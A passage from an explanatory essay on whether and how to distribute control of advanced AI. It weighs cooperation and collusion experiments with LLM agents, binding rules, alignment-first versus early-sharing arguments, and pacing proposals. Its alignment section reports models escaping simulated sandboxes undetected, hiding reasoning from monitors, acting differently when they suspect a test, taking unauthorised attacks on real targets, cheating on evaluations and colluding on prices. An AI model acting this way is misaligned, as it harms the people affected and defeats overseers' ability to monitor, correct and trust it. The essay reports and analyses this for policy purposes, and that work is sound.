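| Arrangement | Average result | After users switch to the best-paid models |
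|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners who can see a player's record | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contract | 80% | 100% |

Giving players more detail, including the records of a partner's earlier partners, reduced the figure from 32 per cent to 23 per cent. The contract result is encouraging for Krier's plan because the agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them. But the software enforced every payment automatically, which no court can do.

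Without such enforcement, imitation can make things worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write 9,216 strategies for users who wanted either a selfish agent or a public-spirited one. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy higher earners' choices. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the group did badly overall. One of the games doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so someone who gives one point gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

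These experiments used smaller or older models than the best available in December 2026, and simple games where only points were at stake. They are reasonable evidence about what happens when owners ask only for profit, but weaker evidence about agents whose owners also want them to be fair.

Agents that cooperate well can also harm everyone else. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical pricing agents that valued future profits raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with one model and 57 per cent with another. When the researchers told agents not to collude, prices fell to 29 per cent below the competitive level. However, a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

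*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. It adds that inspectors cannot detect collusion just by reading the agents' written reasoning. Krier's plan depends on easy communication among agents, so it would need someone to protect the people left out of a deal.

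### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule that applies to everyone can remove the disadvantage of being careful. If every firm must get human approval for certain decisions, no firm loses contracts to a rival that skips this step, though all of them may grow more slowly. Governments could also tax the revenue that AI generates, or forbid AI systems from owning assets. People and companies could still use AI however they liked within these limits.

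Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to combine widely shared power with common institutions. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on relieving poverty at one cent. None of them will give a dollar alone, but together they value each dollar spent at $10, so all would gain from a tax that made everyone contribute. The gain grows with the number of people who share power, as long as they can still act together. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely but warns against highly fragmented governance.

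Rules that require human decisions can easily become a formality. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. It would be better to have people make only a few important decisions, such as those on the use of force, new laws and any increase in an AI system's own authority, and to give them enough time for each. A second AI could check the rest, but Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that if it had the same flaws as the first, their shared mistake would look like agreement.

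Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it. If a firm can save $100 million by ignoring a rule and inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it. If better AI raises the saving to $1 billion, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. Only a very strong authority could collect such fines from the largest companies. It would also need to cover most of the major economies, or the countries that delegated the most to AI would become the most powerful, as in Critch's story.

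Enforcing these rules brings back some of the danger of central control, but inspectors could do it by examining companies' accounts and procedures, much as tax officials do, without monitoring what individuals ask their AI. Governments could also require several independent parties to consent to any change in the rules. Legislators could probably pass the rules most easily while states still need people's work and taxes, because citizens would then have leverage over a government that refused.

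## Whether safety has to be solved first

Most of the arrangements described so far work only if AI systems do what their owners want, which developers cannot yet guarantee. As a result, people who think control of AI should eventually be widely shared disagree about when to share it and who should hold it until then.

### Solving alignment before sharing

In 2015 Sam Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, which assumed that the AIs' owners could control them. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he made control a precondition, suggesting that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets.

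The best argument for solving safety before distributing advanced AI is that waiting is easier to undo. A company that keeps a model for an extra year can still share it later, but nobody can take back a superintelligence that millions of people have copied. If the first such systems could overpower everyone else, giving one to every household would be reckless, even if the same policy became sensible 20 years later. Faults also do more harm when more people use the model. Altman notes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, so even a small misalignment can do great harm in total.

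Altman wants alignment to robustly guarantee that AI will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", which requires more than obedience. An AI aligned in this sense would refuse to help a murderer. His example of misaligned AI is social media feeds, which keep people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. But someone has to find out what people collectively want before developers can build it in, and Altman says only that the world should start discussing this soon.

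Altman also does not say who would decide that the safety problem was solved. If the company that built the AI decides, it can delay sharing it indefinitely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more basic complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman reassured readers about a transition that will go badly by default.

### Distributing power from the start

Boaz Barak doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future. In *All Watched Over*, he points out that bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes. He thinks that "no one entity should be in charge", including the AI itself, since even a model with an excellent character is no substitute for democracy. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start.

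Barak accepts that the risks are real, but argues that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. He would invest in safeguards and judge both the risks and the safeguards by evidence. He argues that trying to achieve perfect safety would fail, and that people would lose their liberty as well.

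Barak's historical cases are a limited guide to AI, because a government that was too relaxed about spies could tighten its rules afterwards but might not get that chance after an AI had escaped control. Barak also admits that the technology favours concentration. The hobbyists of the 1970s could take computing away from mainframe owners because computers were becoming small and cheap, whereas frontier AI needs ever larger data centres.

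Sharing too early and waiting too long could both be irreversible. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that sharing superintelligence at once carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each year of safety research halves this risk. Suppose also that each year of waiting gives whoever holds the AI a 5 per cent chance of making their power permanent. If the world waits *t* years, the chance that something goes irreversibly wrong is

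1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5^*t*) × 0.95^*t*.

In this example, the risk is 20 per cent with no wait, between 14 and 15 per cent after one or two years, and 23 per cent after five, so only the short wait reduces it. If safety research made no progress, every year of waiting would add to the risk. The case for Altman's order therefore depends on safety research advancing faster than the holder's power becomes entrenched.

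### Finding faults together

Others think distribution would itself make AI safer. Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction" and argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If AI could threaten the whole species, he wants more of the best researchers to work on understanding it. The open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 makes a similar case using the example of open-source software, where public code can be more secure than secret code.

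More searchers do find more faults, at least if they look in different ways. If each team that examines a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent teams will find it. Independent outsiders may also be more honest about what they find. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen notes that closed models are tested either by the company itself or by outside groups that have limited access and want to stay on good terms with it. Partly for this reason, he favours open frontier models, though reluctantly and with low confidence.

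But finding a fault helps only if somebody can correct it. When investigators discover a dangerous fault in an airliner, regulators can ground every plane of that type. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the faulty one stays in circulation, and people who want to exploit the fault will keep it.

Independent researchers with deep access to a closed model could find many of the flaws that releasing its weights to everyone would expose, provided that the company could not choose only friendly researchers. The need to find flaws therefore supports Konwinski's research commons better than it supports releasing every model. Konwinski also rejects "openness at all costs".

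### What alignment leaves unsolved

Nielsen mainly argues that solving alignment would not make superintelligence safe, because an obedient AI also obeys people who mean harm. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help create a pandemic. The developer may have trained it to refuse, but others can use the same methods to build a version that helps, and some will want to. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some idealists object to any limit on the truth. He sees the danger in the power that such AI confers, whether humans or machines use it.

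He also expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than restricted ones. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and answers can be checked against reality. Restricting a model requires people to agree on what it should not reveal, but they disagree and change their minds. The same knowledge can serve both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine, electronics and nuclear weapons.

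This exposes a gap in Altman's plan. Even if OpenAI built a superintelligence that served everyone's long-term interests, other people could still build ones that did not. Stopping them all would concentrate power, but letting them go ahead would bring back the danger that one owner attacks first. Distributing superintelligence therefore requires alignment and either good defences or a trustworthy way to limit who can build it.

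Nielsen argues that much alignment work increases the danger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method came out of alignment research, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and so helped start the race to superintelligence. He compares alignment to arm strength in Olympic swimmers, who need strong arms but would swim worse if they trained nothing else. Since companies will pay for alignment anyway, he thinks people who care about safety should work on what the market does not supply, such as better institutions, defences outside the companies, and a pause or slowdown.

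Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, replied that if a single AI ends up in control of everything, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen still regards alignment as one of several goals, and thinks plenty of people will always work on it. Companies kept selling agents that sometimes exceed their instructions in 2026, which casts some doubt on that prediction. Nielsen's argument that alignment is not enough is more convincing than his argument that the market will provide it.

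He concedes that institutions may improve. Someone in 5000 BCE who was told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have expected ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers, but they had thousands of years to do it.

### How far alignment had come by December 2026

Alignment is "not solved", according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Developers therefore rely on monitors to stop AI agents before they do harm. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

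Monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

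AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in detection will reverse by itself.

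Models also often suspect that someone is testing them. Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's tests. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little idea whether this made the model behave better or worse. The results are too reassuring if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, and a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real may do the same in a real situation that it mistakes for a test.

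Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test by AISI, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

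In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites this incident, among others, to show that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend.

Models also cheat in evaluations. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. AISI treats the rates of cheating it detects as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some cases. Even a low rate would matter for agents that do many tasks. An agent that cheated on 1 per cent of tasks, for example, would have a 63 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100.

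### What each arrangement needs first

None of this rules out every kind of distribution, because different arrangements need different safety results. The safety of hosted access depends largely on the provider's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release of December 2025, says that testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. It also says that the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an increase of about 40 times.

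| Arrangement | Safety result it needs first | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Safeguards that customers cannot get round, and monitors that catch misbehaving agents | Safeguards take much longer to defeat, but agents are becoming harder to monitor |
| Open weights | Safeguards that survive retraining, or defences against whatever the model can do | Tamper-resistant training shows promise in small models; defences are improving in software but remain weak in biology |
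| Many developers | Alignment methods that are reliable, and cheap enough for competitors in a hurry to use | Agents from the leading companies still sometimes exceed their instructions |
| Shared authority | Chips that enforce joint decisions, and tests that show keyholders what a model will do | Nobody has built a prototype for joint approval of training, and models often suspect that they are being tested |

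Hosted access is closest to having the safety measures it needs, mainly because a provider can repair a safeguard after someone defeats it. This protects the public from the provider's customers but does not limit the provider's own power. Releasing open weights requires the most safety work beforehand, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterward.

A model that could not help anyone cause a catastrophe needs few of these results before people share it.

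Sharing authority does not have to wait for new chips or for alignment. A legislature can give independent inspectors the right to enter an AI company, or require several parties to approve a release, while the developer keeps the weights. Requiring more approvals may delay a useful release, but it does not give another person a dangerous tool. This partly answers Barak's objection to waiting, because whoever held the AI in the meantime would already have to answer to others.

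### Slowing down or stopping

If sharing AI now and leaving it with a few companies are both dangerous, one response is to delay the most powerful systems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver needs to stop, not just slow to 50, because he still does not know where the edge is.

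People who disagree about whether to distribute control of advanced AI can still agree to delay building it. Someone might think that one secure ruler with a superintelligence would be less dangerous than millions of owners who could each use one to invent new weapons. That person could still prefer to avoid both of these large risks by not building such AI until there are better plans. Someone who fears the ruler more could want the same delay, to strengthen institutions while governments still depend on their citizens.

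Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. He also has a personal reason to weigh the harm of delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the dispute is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that it can be done more than he argues for it. Amodei, as the head of Anthropic, would also lose a great deal from a halt.

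The fear that others would continue is harder to dismiss, because a halt protects people only if every serious developer observes it. As training became cheaper, inspectors would have to search ever smaller sites, so a halt that was fairly unintrusive in its first years could require something close to general surveillance if it lasted for decades. This is a strong reason to use the early years well, but a weaker one for not halting at all.

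### Proposals to buy time

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not call for one. Such tools would concentrate little power if several countries developed and operated them together, but a single government that controlled them could use them to hold back its rivals.

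In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he outlined a law under which companies would assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with the same access as employees. Regular access would help because, as UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns, risks now emerge during development, before a company has a finished product to test. The law would also let the government block risky training.

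The law Amodei proposes would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

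Häggström finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. The longer period would be useful for repairing software but is much shorter than the years Amodei thinks society needs to prepare for engineered pandemics.

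The waiting period might reduce the concentration of power slightly. Anthropic's version restricts only research on future models, so the company could sell a new model to the public during the wait. Customers would then have the model before it helped build a successor. But the promise does not require Anthropic to release anything, and a company could still use the model internally for other purposes, such as lobbying.

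The power to block training carries a larger risk, because a government could use it against companies it disliked. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act without explaining itself. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei would let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm, which would leave some authority outside the federal government. A right to published reasons and a quick court appeal would also help.

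Another question is who should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. The proposal may still be right, but this is a good reason for people outside the leading companies to write the law.

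Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different approach on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

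(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5, so a lower figure means better prediction. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

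A common limit would stop the leader from pulling further ahead while others caught up, so it would tend to spread power among developers. Open-weight models are only months behind, so if the limit stayed in place for a year, anyone could probably download a model close to it. That would be welcome if AI at the limit were safe for anyone to have, but otherwise dangerous models would become common while the agreement held back the frontier. The laboratories would therefore need either a limit low enough for general release or a separate rule about publishing weights. Newcomers would also need protection if the established laboratories judged whose safeguards were adequate.

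### How a slowdown could end

A temporary restriction needs a condition for ending it, and "when alignment is solved" is a poor one. Nobody can prove that an AI will always behave well, so whoever benefits from the restriction could always point to a remaining danger. Barak's fear could come true this way even if everyone acted in good faith.

A measurable condition would be better. For example, a law could allow the next step once independent testers were 95 per cent confident that a model took a seriously harmful unauthorised action in fewer than one run in 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, because if the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be 0.999^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 runs. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and many models now show signs of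 recognising tests, so the testers would also need evidence from actual use and from the model's internal workings. An AI that could cause a catastrophe would need a limit far lower than one failure in 1,000.

A deadline would help prevent the restriction from becoming permanent if nobody can meet the safety condition for lifting it. The restriction could lapse after a year unless the legislature renewed it, with each renewal requiring a larger majority than the last. Companies that benefit from keeping competitors out should have no vote on renewal, and neither should an agency whose existence depends on the restriction. An international version could require several countries to agree to any extension, so that no government could extend it alone.

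Automatic expiry has its own danger, because developers who know the date could have their largest training runs ready to start as soon as the limit ends. Raising the limit in small steps would avoid this. Testers would have time to examine the new models after each step, and governments could stop raising the limit if the results were bad.
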